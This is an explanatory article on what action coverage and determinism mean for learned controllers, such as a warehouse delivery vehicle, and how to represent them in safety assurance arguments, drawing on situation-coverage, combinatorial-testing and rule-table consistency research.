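# Coverage and determinism of learned controllers, and how to show them in an assurance argument

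## What coverage and determinism mean for a learned controller

A learned controller is the part of a machine that chooses the machine's actions using a rule learned in training rather than one written by an engineer. Engineers have tried such controllers on robots, energy systems, cars and air traffic. People who want to put one into service often claim that it has two properties. *Action coverage* means that the controller has an action for every situation on a stated list. *Determinism* means that the same input, in the same internal state, always produces the same action. People usually cite these properties to argue that the machine is safe, but the properties support that conclusion less directly than they seem to.

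A driverless vehicle carries goods along the aisles of a warehouse. Several times a second, its controller uses sensor data to choose one of four actions: proceed, slow, stop, or steer around. It may encounter a person stepping out between two racks, or a pallet lying across half the aisle. Nobody has written a rule such as "if a person is ahead, stop" into the program. If the vehicle stops for people, that is because training adjusted the numbers inside a neural network until stopping became the usual result. Anyone who wants to state what the vehicle does about people therefore has to study how it behaves.

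### Policies, situations and bindings

The controller's *policy*, written π, is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. Control engineers would call it a control law (US National Academies, *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*, 2025).

The usual way to train a policy of this kind is *reinforcement learning*, which works by trial and error. The controller acts, usually in a simulator because its early attempts include crashes, and receives a number called the reward. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over time. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated delivery vehicle much like the one above. It earned reward for getting closer to its goal, lost 0.1 for each timestep inside a zone that might harm its cargo, and lost 10 for hitting an obstacle. Because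 the total covers a whole journey, a policy can score highly even when some of its individual actions are bad.

Each action also changes what the sensors report next. If the vehicle slows for someone in the aisle, that person has time to step aside, and a moment later the sensors report an empty aisle. The controller and its surroundings affect each other over time, and together they form a *closed loop*.

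The *operating domain* is the set of stated conditions under which the vehicle is meant to work, such as level floors, lit aisles, adults on foot and loads below a certain weight. Claims about the vehicle apply only inside that domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes definitions of the operating domain as central to the scheme that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing for certifying AI in aircraft.

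Even in a narrow domain, sensors can deliver far too many different readings to consider one by one. Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues, in *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*, give the example of a 512 by 512 pixel camera image in which each pixel can have any of 2²⁴ colours. The number of possible images has about 1.9 million digits. Engineers therefore group circumstances into *situations*, each treated as a single case, such as "person ahead, no door". A *situation-action binding* is the link between a situation and the action the controller takes in it.

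Grouping circumstances under one label assumes that the controller behaves, or at least fails, alike in all of them. This assumption is called the *uniformity hypothesis*. The table entry "person ahead: stop" covers people standing or crouching, in bright vests or dark coats, and it describes the vehicle's behaviour only as far as the network treats them all the same way. Small changes in the input can change a network's output. The National Academies' report reproduces a well-known case in which AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs, correctly labelled a picture of a school bus, then labelled it an ostrich after a change too small for the eye to notice.

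### One action for every situation

S is the list of situations and A is the set of actions. Coverage means that the controller takes at least one action in A for every situation s in S. Determinism, at the level of the list, means that it takes at most one. Together they mean that it takes exactly one, so π is a *total function* from S to A, written π: S → A, where "total" means that every member of S has a value.

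Either property can fail alone. If the vehicle's software halts with an error whenever a door opens ahead but otherwise behaves consistently, it is deterministic but has incomplete coverage. Software that stops for a pallet on Monday and steers around the same pallet on Tuesday, with identical readings and internal state, covers the situation but is not deterministic.

Learned policies are often nondeterministic by design. Imrie and colleagues define a policy as the field usually does, as a map from each state to a probability distribution over actions, so a controller facing a pallet might stop with probability 0.9 and steer around it with probability 0.1. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes a controller, built for a trial on live traffic data, that works this way during training. Its network turns the state of the airspace into a distribution, and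 the agent samples an action from it. The policy is then fixed for the trial. Fixing a policy stops the probabilities from changing, but the controller can still sample from them, so a claim that the policy is frozen does not establish that it is deterministic. To make it deterministic, developers need a further step, such as always taking the most probable action.

The definition of determinism mentions internal state because some policies have memory. A vehicle that detected someone walking behind a rack three seconds ago may sensibly slow in an aisle that now looks empty, where it would otherwise proceed. The same sensor reading can therefore lead to different actions without any randomness. The engineers need to split the list's "empty aisle" entry in two, according to whether the vehicle has recently detected a person nearby.

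Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024) define determinism for software in general in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*. A program step is deterministic if the contents of memory before it fix the contents afterwards. For example, if x is 7, the step "add 1 to x" makes it 8 and leaves every other variable unchanged, a condition they call crucial. When all the steps are like this, the starting memory and the sequence of inputs fix the whole course of the program. They call such a program *nominally* deterministic, because a faulty or overheated processor can depart from what the program text specifies.

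Ladkin and colleagues then distinguish determinism from predictability, which people often confuse. A pseudo-random number generator is deterministic because the same prompt always yields the same number, but it is designed so that the only practical way to find out the number is to run the program. They also describe a short loop that applies a simple formula to a starting value a very large number of times, then sets y to 1 if the result is below 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. Every operation is deterministic, yet it is practically impossible to predict y. Similarly, a large neural network can produce the same action every time engineers replay a recorded reading, while they have no way to tell what it will do with a slightly different reading without trying it.

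### Action coverage, test coverage and training coverage

"The controller covers every situation" is ambiguous. It may refer to action coverage, as defined above. It may also refer to *test coverage*, the share of the listed situations, or of their combinations, that the testers have exercised, or to *training coverage*, the share of situations, or of situation-action pairs, that occurred during training.

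Suppose the list includes "forklift reversing out of a doorway", but the simulator used for training had no forklifts and the testers never staged the case. Training coverage and test coverage both have a gap, but action coverage does not. A neural network turns any input array of numbers into an output array, whatever the input depicts, so the vehicle will do *something* when the forklift appears. With hand-written rules, a forgotten situation can show up as a missing rule, which a reviewer can spot. With a network, an arbitrary action fills the gap and nobody notices. A network therefore provides full action coverage almost automatically, so this coverage alone is weak evidence for an assurance argument.

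Training coverage is also ambiguous, because it can count either situations or situation-action pairs. A controller may have met "person ahead" ten thousand times in training without ever trying to steer around the person. Counting situations would then show excellent coverage, even though the controller has no experience of what steering around the person leads to.

The coverage of training data is also hard to measure. The National Academies explain that raw sensor inputs have so many dimensions that each input lies far from every other, so there is no obvious sense in which a set of examples "covers" the space between them. Many projects also reuse data that was collected for another purpose and has no clear boundaries. A learned controller outputs an action whether or not its training data covers the input. The National Academies warn that nobody can trust a learned model on inputs outside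 that coverage, and that existing methods have difficulty deciding whether a new input is outside it.

Imrie and colleagues separate training from testing both in their definitions and in how the work is organised. They ask the developers for a training plan and an internal test plan, while an independent team writes a verification plan that the developers do not see. Under "completeness", they ask how well the data, or the simulator that generates it, covers the operating domain. Action coverage is a property of the controller itself, whereas these plans and checks concern what people did to it before it went into service.

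### A controller that always drives at full speed

A warehouse vehicle whose policy is to drive straight ahead at full speed in every situation would run over anyone who stepped into its path, but it would still have complete action coverage and be deterministic. Its action coverage is complete because it has an action for every situation on the list. It is deterministic because the same situation always gets the same action, and it is likely to be more reliably deterministic than any sophisticated controller. Testers could even report full test coverage after exercising every listed situation and confirming that the vehicle did what its table of bindings specified.

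The example is silly, but there are many like it. With four actions and the sixteen situations of the grid in the next section, there are 4¹⁶ total functions from situations to actions, or about 4.3 billion. All of them have coverage and determinism, but very few are policies that anyone would deploy near people.

The full-speed controller lacks a further property, which is that the action bound to each situation must be safe in that situation. If Safe(s) is the set of acceptable actions in situation s, the claim is that π(s) belongs to Safe(s) for every s in S. People can check this claim because coverage gives every situation an action to examine, and determinism means that the action an examiner approves today is the one the controller will take in the same situation tomorrow.

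It is hard to decide which actions belong in Safe(s). Even stopping, which seems cautious, can be unsafe if the vehicle stops in a fire exit or just in front of another vehicle that is following closely. Imrie and colleagues argue that for reinforcement learning it is difficult to call single state-action pairs safe or unsafe, and that assessors should look at sequences of steps. For example, one of their requirements is that the vehicle must not spend more than 20 timesteps in zones that might harm its cargo. Only a sequence of wheel commands can break this rule, and each command is acceptable on its own.

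Their results also include a more realistic example than the full-speed controller. The trained network, a deep deterministic policy gradient model, returns exactly one pair of wheel speeds for any set of its 48 range readings, so it has both coverage and determinism. Besides the limit on time in the zones, the requirements were that the vehicle reach its goal with energy to spare in at least 60% of missions and hit the obstacle in no more than 10%. In 500 trials with objects placed at random, it reached the goal 60.8% of the time, spent an average of 15.5 timesteps in the zones and collided in 5.4% of missions. That counted as a pass, although the average doesn't show how many missions exceeded 20 timesteps. The verification team then ran 250 trials that began 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. Success fell to 57.6% and average time in the zones rose to 23.5 timesteps, so the vehicle failed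 both of those requirements even though the controller's coverage and determinism had not changed.

### Assurance arguments and the wish for predictable software

An *assurance argument* organises these pieces for whoever must decide whether the vehicle may share an aisle with people. It is a structured chain from a safety claim, through sub-claims, to evidence, and together with that evidence it forms a *safety case*. For the warehouse, the top claim might be that the vehicle is acceptably safe among pedestrians in this building. Sub-claims would say that the list of situations is adequate, that each situation has one action, that the action is repeatable, and that it is safe. For circumstances off the list, the argument might rely on a *fallback*, a simpler, separately assured behaviour that takes over when the learned controller shouldn't be trusted. A later section gives a full argument.

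Engineers often draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, which *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) explains briefly. Rectangles hold claims, parallelograms hold the strategy that links a claim to its sub-claims, and rounded boxes hold context, such as what "acceptably safe" means here. A diamond marks a claim that still needs support.

In the same paper, Bragg and Habli explain why safety engineers have wanted predictable software. Most safety standards, they write, are designed for systems that give the same output for the same inputs and starting conditions. Designers predict how such a system will behave and interact with its surroundings, constrain it accordingly, and build the safety case on those predictions. If the predictions stop holding, confidence in the case falls and someone has to review the argument. Testing also depends on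 repeatability, because a passed test is evidence about later runs only if the software would do the same thing again. *Main sources of variability and non-determinism in AD software* (Alcon, Brando and colleagues, 2023) describes deterministic execution as a step, in automotive and avionics standards, towards an argument that a system's timing is correct.

A controller that keeps learning in service cannot be assumed to be deterministic, because further training may change its output for the same input. Forsberg and colleagues reply that a network that does not train during operation is deterministic, since the same input always gives the same output. But they add that engineers can still get only a statistical description of what the network does, because training cannot use the full input space and real signals always carry some distortion.

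It is also unclear how far practice ever matched the ideal. In *Deterministic or not?*, an August 2024 message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin questioned whether it is reasonable to expect deterministic behaviour in safety-related settings generally, citing inconsistent failures in civil aviation control software. Ladkin agreed that nobody wants these failures and that they are rightly an airworthiness issue, but thought that saying behaviour "should" be deterministic in all such settings probably goes beyond the state of the practice.

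### Kurd and Kelly's criteria

An early attempt to say what a safety argument for a neural network would need came in 2003 from Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*. Networks were already in use in medicine, industrial control and defence, but in safety-critical work they only gave advice, because nobody had produced a convincing argument for trusting them with more. Research had concentrated on better scores on test data. Kurd and Kelly took their idea of a safety case from the British Defence Standard 00-55, which asks for "a well-organised and reasoned justification based on objective evidence", and looked for what could fill it. Their top claim, G1, is that the network is acceptably safe to perform a specified function. Four criteria stand under it:

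- G2: the network has learned the correct mapping from inputs to outputs. "Correct" means agreement with a target function, and the network may cover only part of that function.
- G3: the network's observable behaviour is predictable and repeatable.
- G4: the network tolerates faults in its inputs, a fault being an input outside the specified set. Kurd and Kelly treat this one as optional, depending on the application.
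- G5: the network does not create hazardous outputs, whatever the state of its inputs. They suggest output monitors or bounds as possible means.

The explanation that follows G3 is mostly about keeping the network safe while it learns, though G3's wording sounds like determinism and a reader could easily cite it as such. "Repeatable" means that further learning must not spoil a mapping that was valid before, and "predictable" refers to the examples the network learned in training. The worry was that a network adapting to a changed environment can forget what it once had right. A controller with frozen weights cannot forget, so it meets the "repeatable" half automatically. So does a controller that samples its actions from frozen probabilities, even though it is not deterministic. Kurd and Kelly mention the option of allowing learning in development and forbidding it in service, which would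 protect the safety argument from later changes but somewhat reduce the adaptability that made networks attractive.

The full-speed vehicle shows why Kurd and Kelly needed more than G3. Its behaviour is completely predictable and repeatable. It even meets G4 in a sense, since no sensor fault will change what it does. It fails G2 and G5, provided that the target function says to stop for people. Kurd and Kelly define a hazardous output as one that lies outside a specified set or the target function, so a network that faithfully reproduced a wrong action in the target would pass. The criteria therefore depend on the target having been set correctly beforehand through hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways a system could cause harm.

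Their later work tried to build networks that could meet the criteria. Kurd and Kelly (2005), in *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control*, described a hybrid network that represents knowledge as fuzzy rules (if-then rules whose conditions hold by degrees) and uses safety constraints to deal with identified failure modes. Kurd, Kelly and Austin (2007), in *Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems*, added a safety lifecycle for such networks, but still reported that networks typically had advisory roles.

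Regulators have only recently begun to address reinforcement learning. According to Unmanned Airspace, EASA's first formal rule proposal on AI covers supervised and unsupervised learning, which find patterns in data with and without labels, and leaves reinforcement learning to a future extension. Meanwhile, EASA (2026) has added reinforcement learning to the proposed third issue of its AI concept paper, which was open for comment until 12 August 2026.

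## Listing the situations the controller can meet

The claim that π(s) belongs to Safe(s) for every s in S depends on S, the list of situations the controller can meet. Someone has to write this list, usually before the vehicle has run into any trouble, and nobody will check the controller's action in a situation that the list leaves out. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) calls it impossible to enumerate every conceivable driving situation, and the situations in a warehouse are only somewhat easier to list, since a person can stand in countless places and postures. Engineers therefore divide the operating domain into a coarse grid, and choosing that grid well is most of the difficulty.

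### From an operating domain to a list

The list usually starts from a tree that describes the domain. *SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025) uses one for a drone that surveys an underground mine. The tree's branches include dust, light, methane, machinery, crew, and the materials of the roof, walls and floor. Combining the leaves gives thousands of cases, more than the team had the resources to simulate.

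The first step is to choose factors. The team kept five: whether the mission involves turning a corner, whether there is an obstacle on the path, whether any waypoint is near a wall, the lighting, and whether a person is present. The second step is to choose values for each factor. The team gave each factor two, so lighting became either "default" or "total darkness". The third step is to combine the values, which here gives 2⁵ = 32 situations.

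The description of the mine mentions dust and methane, but the list leaves them out. The team says a short list was easier to code, and that testers have to decide where to begin because the space of situations is limitless. The list also has no row for a dimly lit tunnel, because it matches neither lighting value.

Finer values would fix that, but they would also multiply the number of situations. *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Tahir and Alexander, 2021) tests a simulated car at a T-junction. It gives eight weather and road-surface factors six levels each, and combines these with 12 ways in which the car's path could cross another car's. That makes 6⁸ × 12, or about 20 million situations, for one type of junction and one other vehicle.

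The fourth step is to remove combinations that cannot happen. Lesage and Alexander (2021), in *SASSI*, studied a robot arm that carries metal parts between a workbench and a spot welder, with a human operator nearby. Their conditions included the operator being in the robot's cell, at the bench, and at the welder. The welder is inside the cell, so "at the welder but not in the cell" should be impossible, and so should "at the bench and at the welder". They left such pairs in the count, which is partly why none of their six search methods covered more than about 55% of the pairs of conditions. But they note that an operator who climbed onto the welder would be at the welder without being in the cell. People sometimes write "impossible" when they mean that nobody ought to do it, so each deletion needs a written reason.

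The fifth step adds situations from hazard analysis. Lesage and Alexander used STPA (Systems Theoretic Process Analysis), in which analysts draw a diagram of what controls what, then ask when each control action would be unsafe. This gave them entries such as "the arm moves while the cell is obstructed". They then simulated 6,000 configurations and found hazards they had not expected from the analysis. In some runs the operator collided with a stationary arm. The analysts had never treated the operator's movement as an action that could be unsafe, because the diagram had no controller for the operator. The simulations also showed that the arm could reach outside the cell and hit someone there. Hazard analysis is a good source of rows for the list, but it misses some hazards, so the engineers should expect to return to this step after testing.

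### Why code, requirements and scenarios are not enough

Software testers already had several measures of how thorough their testing was. In *Situation coverage*, Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015) argued that all of them can miss what matters for a robot moving about in the world. In one of their examples, a courier robot avoids a pile-up by swerving onto the grass next to a crowd of children. It has calculated that it can stop in time on grass, but the grass is covered in snow, and the robot slides towards the children with its brakes locked.

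Testers who measure code coverage run tests until every line or branch of the program has executed. If the program distinguishes dry, wet and icy weather, tests can cover all three branches without revealing that it doesn't handle snow. The measure is even weaker for a learned controller. In *Assured Autonomy*, slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Kuhn (2021) explains that a neural network's code stays the same while its connections and weights vary. Almost any input runs the same code, so a single drive down an empty aisle could achieve close to 100% coverage.

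Requirements coverage means testing everything in the requirements document, which does not help if the document omits a condition such as snow. Scenario coverage means running a representative set of scripted sequences. Alexander and colleagues expect such sets to be small and think much of the interesting behaviour starts once the robot has to act outside the script.

They proposed *situation coverage* instead, a form of test coverage that counts external situations. In their example, roads can leave a junction in any of four compass directions, which gives 15 possible junction shapes. A car must deal with four types of road user (car, bicycle, lorry and pedestrian) at each type of junction, so the testers have 15 × 4 = 60 situations to cover.

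Testers can tick a box in two ways. In the *macro* form, they tick the box for meeting a lorry at a T-junction if the map contains both. In the *micro* form, they watch the run and tick it only if the car meets the lorry at the junction. The micro form gives better evidence but is harder to achieve, because testers control only the starting conditions. With a learned controller in a closed loop, the vehicle's own choices also affect which situations arise. If a warehouse vehicle turns away whenever it detects a forklift in the distance, testers may never be able to tick "forklift close ahead", however many forklifts they put in the building.

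Alexander and colleagues warn against relying on their own measure, situation coverage, by itself. A car might fail to allow for the length of a lorry and turn across the junction before the lorry's back wheels have cleared it. That fault would show up only for certain directions of approach and certain timings, and the 60 boxes include neither, so testers could fill every box and still miss it. A program that generates tests to fill boxes may also fill each one in the least demanding way. They suggest filling each box perhaps ten times with different runs. They also say it is quite unclear how much confidence a score below 100% justifies.

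### When two circumstances count as one situation

Counting a situation as covered after one run, or even ten, is reasonable only under the uniformity hypothesis. Alexander and colleagues think a coverage measure has little value without a theory that makes this hypothesis plausible, and they suggest three possible bases for such a theory. Testers could draw on experience of what has caused trouble for similar systems. They could use an abstract model of a robot and group circumstances that are equivalent in the model. Or they could divide the environment systematically, from very general categories down to concrete ones.

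All three grounds are weaker for a learned controller. Alexander and colleagues doubt that experience with existing systems carries over to robots, which resemble neither human workers nor traditional software. The other two grounds produce categories that make sense to an engineer, but a network trained on sensor readings may not divide situations the same way. If most people in the simulator wore bright vests, the network may treat "person ahead" as two situations, one with a vest and one without.

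Testing can show that a grouping is wrong. If the vehicle stops for a person in a vest but drives on towards a person in a dark coat, "person ahead" needs splitting. For example, when Tahir and Alexander spread their tests evenly over the 12 ways of meeting another car, every way that produced crashes also produced runs without one. Weather explains some of the difference, which is a reason to include it in the label. Agreement between tests is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the vehicle may behave differently with a coat that hasn't been tested. Alexander and colleagues accept that experiments can expose the limits of a coverage measure but cannot, in practice, show that it is adequate at the levels of reliability that safety-critical work demands. Splitting a grouping may also not help, because the vehicle's sensors may be unable to tell the new situations apart, a problem covered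 in the section on repeatable actions.

### Experiments with planted faults

Researchers have checked whether situation coverage helps testers find faults. They planted faults in a simulated vehicle's software and compared tests guided by situation coverage with random tests.

In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, Hawkins and Alexander (2019) had a car search a road map for a target. They described each map by three distances: from the target to the previous junction, from the target to the nearest obstacle, and from the car's start to the target. Six levels for each distance gave 6³ = 216 cells. The guided method generated 20,000 maps at random and simulated only those that fell into an empty cell. The random method had the same computing time and simulated every map it generated.

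Over five repetitions, the guided tests covered about 80% of the cells and the random tests 36%, but both methods found all seven planted faults. The average map revealed 5.05 faults with guidance and 4.50 without. In a further set of runs, differences in coverage accounted for only about 17% of the variation in how often the tests found a fault. Hawkins and Alexander partly attribute these results to their car, which had an accident in about a third of runs even with no fault planted. To distinguish the effects of planted faults from these accidents, they had used the faults that were easiest to trigger, and random testing finds easy faults too.

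Tahir and Alexander tested a car that used a camera and a neural network to detect other vehicles. They planted three faults in the settings around the network, for example by making the car ignore another vehicle unless the network was 95% confident of it. Without these faults, the car crashed in 30 of 100 runs under both random and coverage-guided testing. The faults added 39, 24 and 10 crashes under random testing, and 28, 21 and 7 under coverage-guided testing. With 100 runs each, these differences could be chance, but they don't suggest that coverage-guided testing finds more crashes.

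Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, suspected that these faults had been too crude, and repeated the experiment with milder ones. They raised the confidence threshold from its normal 70% to 80% instead of 95%. They expected coverage-guided testing to do better this time, but random testing did better again. In the guided tests, the car had fewer crashes with one of the faults than with no fault, which gives an idea of how noisy the results were. Lesage and Alexander, who searched for hazards around their robot arm instead of planting faults, found almost no difference between random search and five guided searches with 1,000 runs each.

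The only large effect comes from a method that does not aim at coverage. In *Targeting the Right Situations*, Proma (2026) planted five faults in a mine drone's flight software and ran each ten times per method. Random tests detected a fault in 12 of the 50 runs (24%), while tests restricted to high-risk situations detected one in 48 (96%). A set of expert rules scored the risk of each situation from 0 to 1, and only scores above 0.7 counted as high-risk. Dark, narrow tunnels scored near the top. Proma gives no failure rate for the unmodified drone in these high-risk situations. In the earlier mine study, a drone with no planted faults hit a bar when flying in total darkness, so some of the 48 detections may be crashes that any version of the software would have had. In *Fuzzifying the Operational Design Domain*, Proma, Bin Firoz and Paterson (2026) report that their graded scoring moves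 many situations from high to medium risk, so a tester using the 0.7 cut-off would skip them.

So far, covering more situations has not reliably found more faults. None of these experiments planted a fault in a learned policy, say by leaving forklifts out of its training, so they are only indirect evidence about learned controllers. Situation coverage did make the failure rate for each situation more trustworthy, which an assurance argument also needs. Tahir and Alexander's guided tests gave each of the 12 junction situations a similar number of runs. Their random tests gave some situations a failure rate of 100%, which they attributed to the uneven spread of runs. However, their generator balanced each factor separately, and 100 runs can cover at most 100 of the 20 million combinations of factors.

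### A grid of sixteen warehouse situations

*Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (Proma, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) bases its calculations on a short list of situations. The vehicle patrols a warehouse whose rooms are connected by automatic doors, among human workers and other vehicles. Four yes/no factors define the situations: whether the vehicle is passing through a door, whether a static obstacle is on its path, whether a person is present, and whether another vehicle is present. This gives 2⁴ = 16 situations, s1 to s16.

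Each situation has assigned probabilities for what happens next. In s1, where all four answers are "no", the vehicle stays in s1 with probability 0.85. Another vehicle appears with probability 0.05 (a move to s2), a person appears with probability 0.03 (s3), and the vehicle goes through a door with probability 0.06 (s9). The remaining 0.01 is the probability of failure, which covers collisions and any other breach of the safety requirements. The failure probability is 0.076 from s2 and 0.07 from s3.

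These numbers define a *Markov chain*, a model that jumps from state to state with probabilities that depend only on the present state. Failure is an extra state that the chain never leaves. If δ(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′, the probability pₙ(s) of failing within n steps is

pₙ(s) = δ(s, fail) + Σ δ(s, s′) pₙ₋₁(s′), with p₀(s) = 0,

where the sum runs over all the situations. From s1, the probability of failing within two steps is 0.01 + 0.85 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.076 + 0.03 × 0.07 = 0.0244, plus a contribution from s9. Proma and colleagues gave the chain to a *probabilistic model checker*, a program that works out such probabilities exactly for a given model, and asked for the probability of failure in fewer than ten steps.

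| Situation | Door | Obstacle | Person | Other vehicle | Probability of failure in fewer than ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | no | no | no | no | 0.20 |
| s2 | no | no | no | yes | 0.44 |
| s3 | no | no | yes | no | 0.37 |
| s4 | no | no | yes | yes | 0.22 |
| s5 | no | yes | no | no | 0.28 |
| s6 | no | yes | no | yes | 0.42 |
| s7 | no | yes | yes | no | 0.16 |
| s8 | no | yes | yes | yes | 0.11 |
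| s9 | yes | no | no | no | 0.23 |
| s10 | yes | no | no | yes | 0.36 |
| s11 | yes | no | yes | no | 0.29 |
| s12 | yes | no | yes | yes | 0.18 |
| s13–s16 | yes | yes | either | either | not in the model |

The calculation accounts for movement between situations, which a list of situations cannot show. Nine steps at s1's failure rate of 0.01 would give a total of about 0.09. The model gives 0.20 because the vehicle moves from the quiet aisle of s1 into busier ones.

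Probably nobody measured these numbers. Proma and colleagues write that the numbers come from system tests, but they don't report the number of runs, the length of a step or any margins of error, and they present the warehouse as a case to illustrate and assess the method. The results are also strange, because the safest situation in the table is s8, where an obstacle, a person and another vehicle are all present, and an empty aisle is less safe. A very cautious vehicle might behave like that, but Proma and colleagues don't offer that explanation. The figures are better read as a demonstration of the method than as evidence about any real vehicle.

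The chain also depends on a weaker form of the uniformity hypothesis. A failure probability between 0 and 1 allows for the vehicle failing in some of the circumstances under a label and not in others. But the model still assumes that this probability is the same however the vehicle reached the label, so someone who has just stepped out from behind a rack counts the same as someone who has been in plain view for a minute.

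### The four missing situations

The last row of the table matters most for a claim of completeness. Proma and colleagues exclude from the final grid any situation that did not occur during testing. In their example, they "assume" that s13 to s16 did not occur, which leaves 12 situations. They acknowledge that this exclusion could remove rare but safety-critical situations and make the verification less complete.

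In each of the four situations deleted from the grid, a quarter of the total, the vehicle is passing through a door with an obstacle in its path. These situations therefore combine two known sources of danger. The hazard analysis had identified doors as critical, and one of the three safety requirements is that the vehicle must slow down in narrow passages such as doorways.

Deleting the rows makes the model checker treat a blocked doorway as impossible, so a vehicle that always crashed in blocked doorways would get the same failure probabilities as one that never did. Deleting them also raises the coverage score, because testers who exercised 12 of the 16 original situations can report 12 out of 12.

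A situation that nobody has seen may still be possible. If the vehicle had completed 1,000 independent missions without meeting a blocked doorway, a standard statistical rule would give 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3 blocked doorways per 1,000 missions. At a rate below that limit, there could still be one every week in a busy warehouse. It would be better to keep the four rows and mark them "not tested". Action coverage still has to hold for all 16 situations.

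### Covering pairs and triples

Sixteen situations are few enough to test one by one, but each extra yes/no factor doubles that number. Ten factors give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 situations, and twenty give more than a million. *Combinatorial coverage*, which NIST has done much to develop, avoids this growth by counting combinations of a few factors at a time.

Kuhn gives an example with four yes/no variables and four tests. With the variables renamed after the warehouse factors, the tests are:

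| Test | Door | Obstacle | Person | Other vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (s1) | no | no | no | no |
| 2 (s7) | no | yes | yes | no |
| 3 (s10) | yes | no | no | yes |
| 4 (s8) | no | yes | yes | yes |

Four factors form six pairs, and each pair can take four combinations of values, so there are 24 combinations to cover. Obstacle and other vehicle, for example, appear as no/no, yes/no, no/yes and yes/yes, so that pair is complete, but door and obstacle never appear as yes/yes. The tests cover 19 of the 24 combinations, or 79%, but only four of the 16 situations, or 25%.

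The saving grows with the number of factors. A tutorial by SBA Research (2019), an Austrian research centre, gives an example with ten on/off factors, in which the tests must cover every combination of settings for any three factors. There are 120 triples with eight settings each, which makes 960 combinations. Each test sets all ten factors and so covers one setting of every triple, so at least eight tests are needed. Thirteen are enough, whereas testing every combination of all ten factors would take 1,024.

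Testers can also measure what share of the relevant combinations an existing test set covers. A NIST report suggests that covering 90% to 100% of them probably leaves less risk than covering a much smaller share.

The case for counting small combinations comes from experience with ordinary software. *Combinatorial testing for building reliable systems*, by Raunak, Kuhn and colleagues, cites studies in which almost every defect came from an interaction of a few parameters or settings, and Kuhn says failures usually involve one to six factors. Some accidents with automated vehicles look similar, such as one where the camera failed to pick out a truck because of two factors, the truck being white and the sky bright. But Kuhn lists as an open question whether the pattern holds for autonomous systems in general.

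Kuhn describes an encouraging result with learned image classifiers, using two sets of satellite images, one from Southern and one from Northern California, with aircraft in some of the images. A model trained on the southern set, which was about twice as large, did worse on the northern images, while a model trained on the northern set did not get worse on the southern ones. Differences in which pairs of feature values each set contained may explain this. About 12% of the pairs in the northern images never occurred in the southern set, but only 2% of the southern pairs were missing from the northern set. This is one comparison, and Kuhn says the link between such counts and accuracy needs much more work.

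Combinatorial coverage leaves a lot out. The thirteen tests that cover every triple leave 1,011 of the 1,024 full situations untried, and a failure that needs four factors together may occur in one of those. The count also ignores order, but a person who appears before the door opens may be a different problem from one who appears after. In a later talk to a US nuclear regulators' workshop, Kuhn says that measures of test adequacy must consider sequences of inputs as well as combinations. A covered pair means only that the two values occurred together in some test. Kuhn's slides describe a tested combination as one for which the code works. That needs the uniformity hypothesis again, because a vehicle that copes with a person in a doorway may not cope when another vehicle is coming the other way.

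A set of situations can also score highly and still have an obvious gap. The 12 situations that remained in Proma and colleagues' grid are 75% of the original 16. They cover 28 of the 32 triples (88%) and 23 of the 24 pairs (96%). The one missing pair is a door with an obstacle in the way.

### Complete relative to which list

All these percentages describe the same tests of the same vehicle, and they differ only because the list of situations differs. Suppose testers have covered all 16 warehouse situations, but the grid ignores lighting. Adding "lit" and "dark" doubles the list to 32, and if every test took place with the lights on, coverage falls from 100% to 50%. The crash in the dark mine suggests that lighting can matter a great deal. Adding floor condition and load would lengthen the list further, and no calculation on the original 16 situations could reveal that these factors were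 missing.

"The controller covers every situation" therefore has no definite meaning without the list of situations. For the warehouse, a checkable claim would be that all 16 combinations of the four factors' values have an action, and that testers have exercised 12 of them, with the untested four all involving a blocked doorway. It would include the list of factors and their values. It would also identify lighting, floor condition and load as factors left off the list, with an explanation of what keeps them constant in this building or how the vehicle will detect that they have changed (covered in the section on unlisted situations). Such a claim sounds weaker than "complete", but a reviewer who knows the building can object, for example, that the lighting isn't constant because the night-shift lights are on a timer.

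## Checking that every situation has exactly one action

With the sixteen warehouse situations written down, the engineers can check whether the vehicle has exactly one action for each. If people wrote the vehicle's rules by hand, a program can do this. Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw (1996), in *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications*, mention a 1968 program, DETRAN, that looked for missing and conflicting cases in tables of rules. The same checks work on some learned controllers, but a neural network passes them regardless of what it has learned, so the engineers have to check something else for a network.

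### Coverage and disjointness as formulas

A rule table pairs conditions c₁, c₂, …, cₙ with actions. It passes the *coverage* check if

c₁ ∨ c₂ ∨ … ∨ cₙ is true in every situation,

where ∨ means "or", so at least one rule always applies. It passes the *disjointness* check if, for every pair of different rules i and j,

cᵢ ∧ cⱼ is false in every situation,

where ∧ means "and", so no two rules ever apply together. A table that passes both checks is a total function from situations to actions.

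Heitmeyer and colleagues, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, illustrate the checks with a simplified system that adds coolant to a nuclear reactor when water pressure falls too low, unless an operator has overridden it. At low pressure, the table should have two entries: "overridden", which turns the coolant off, and "not overridden", which turns it on. Suppose the writer leaves out the "not". If the operator has overridden the system, both entries apply and the coolant must be on and off at once, so the table fails the determinism check. If the operator hasn't, neither entry applies even though the reactor needs coolant, so the table also fails the coverage check.

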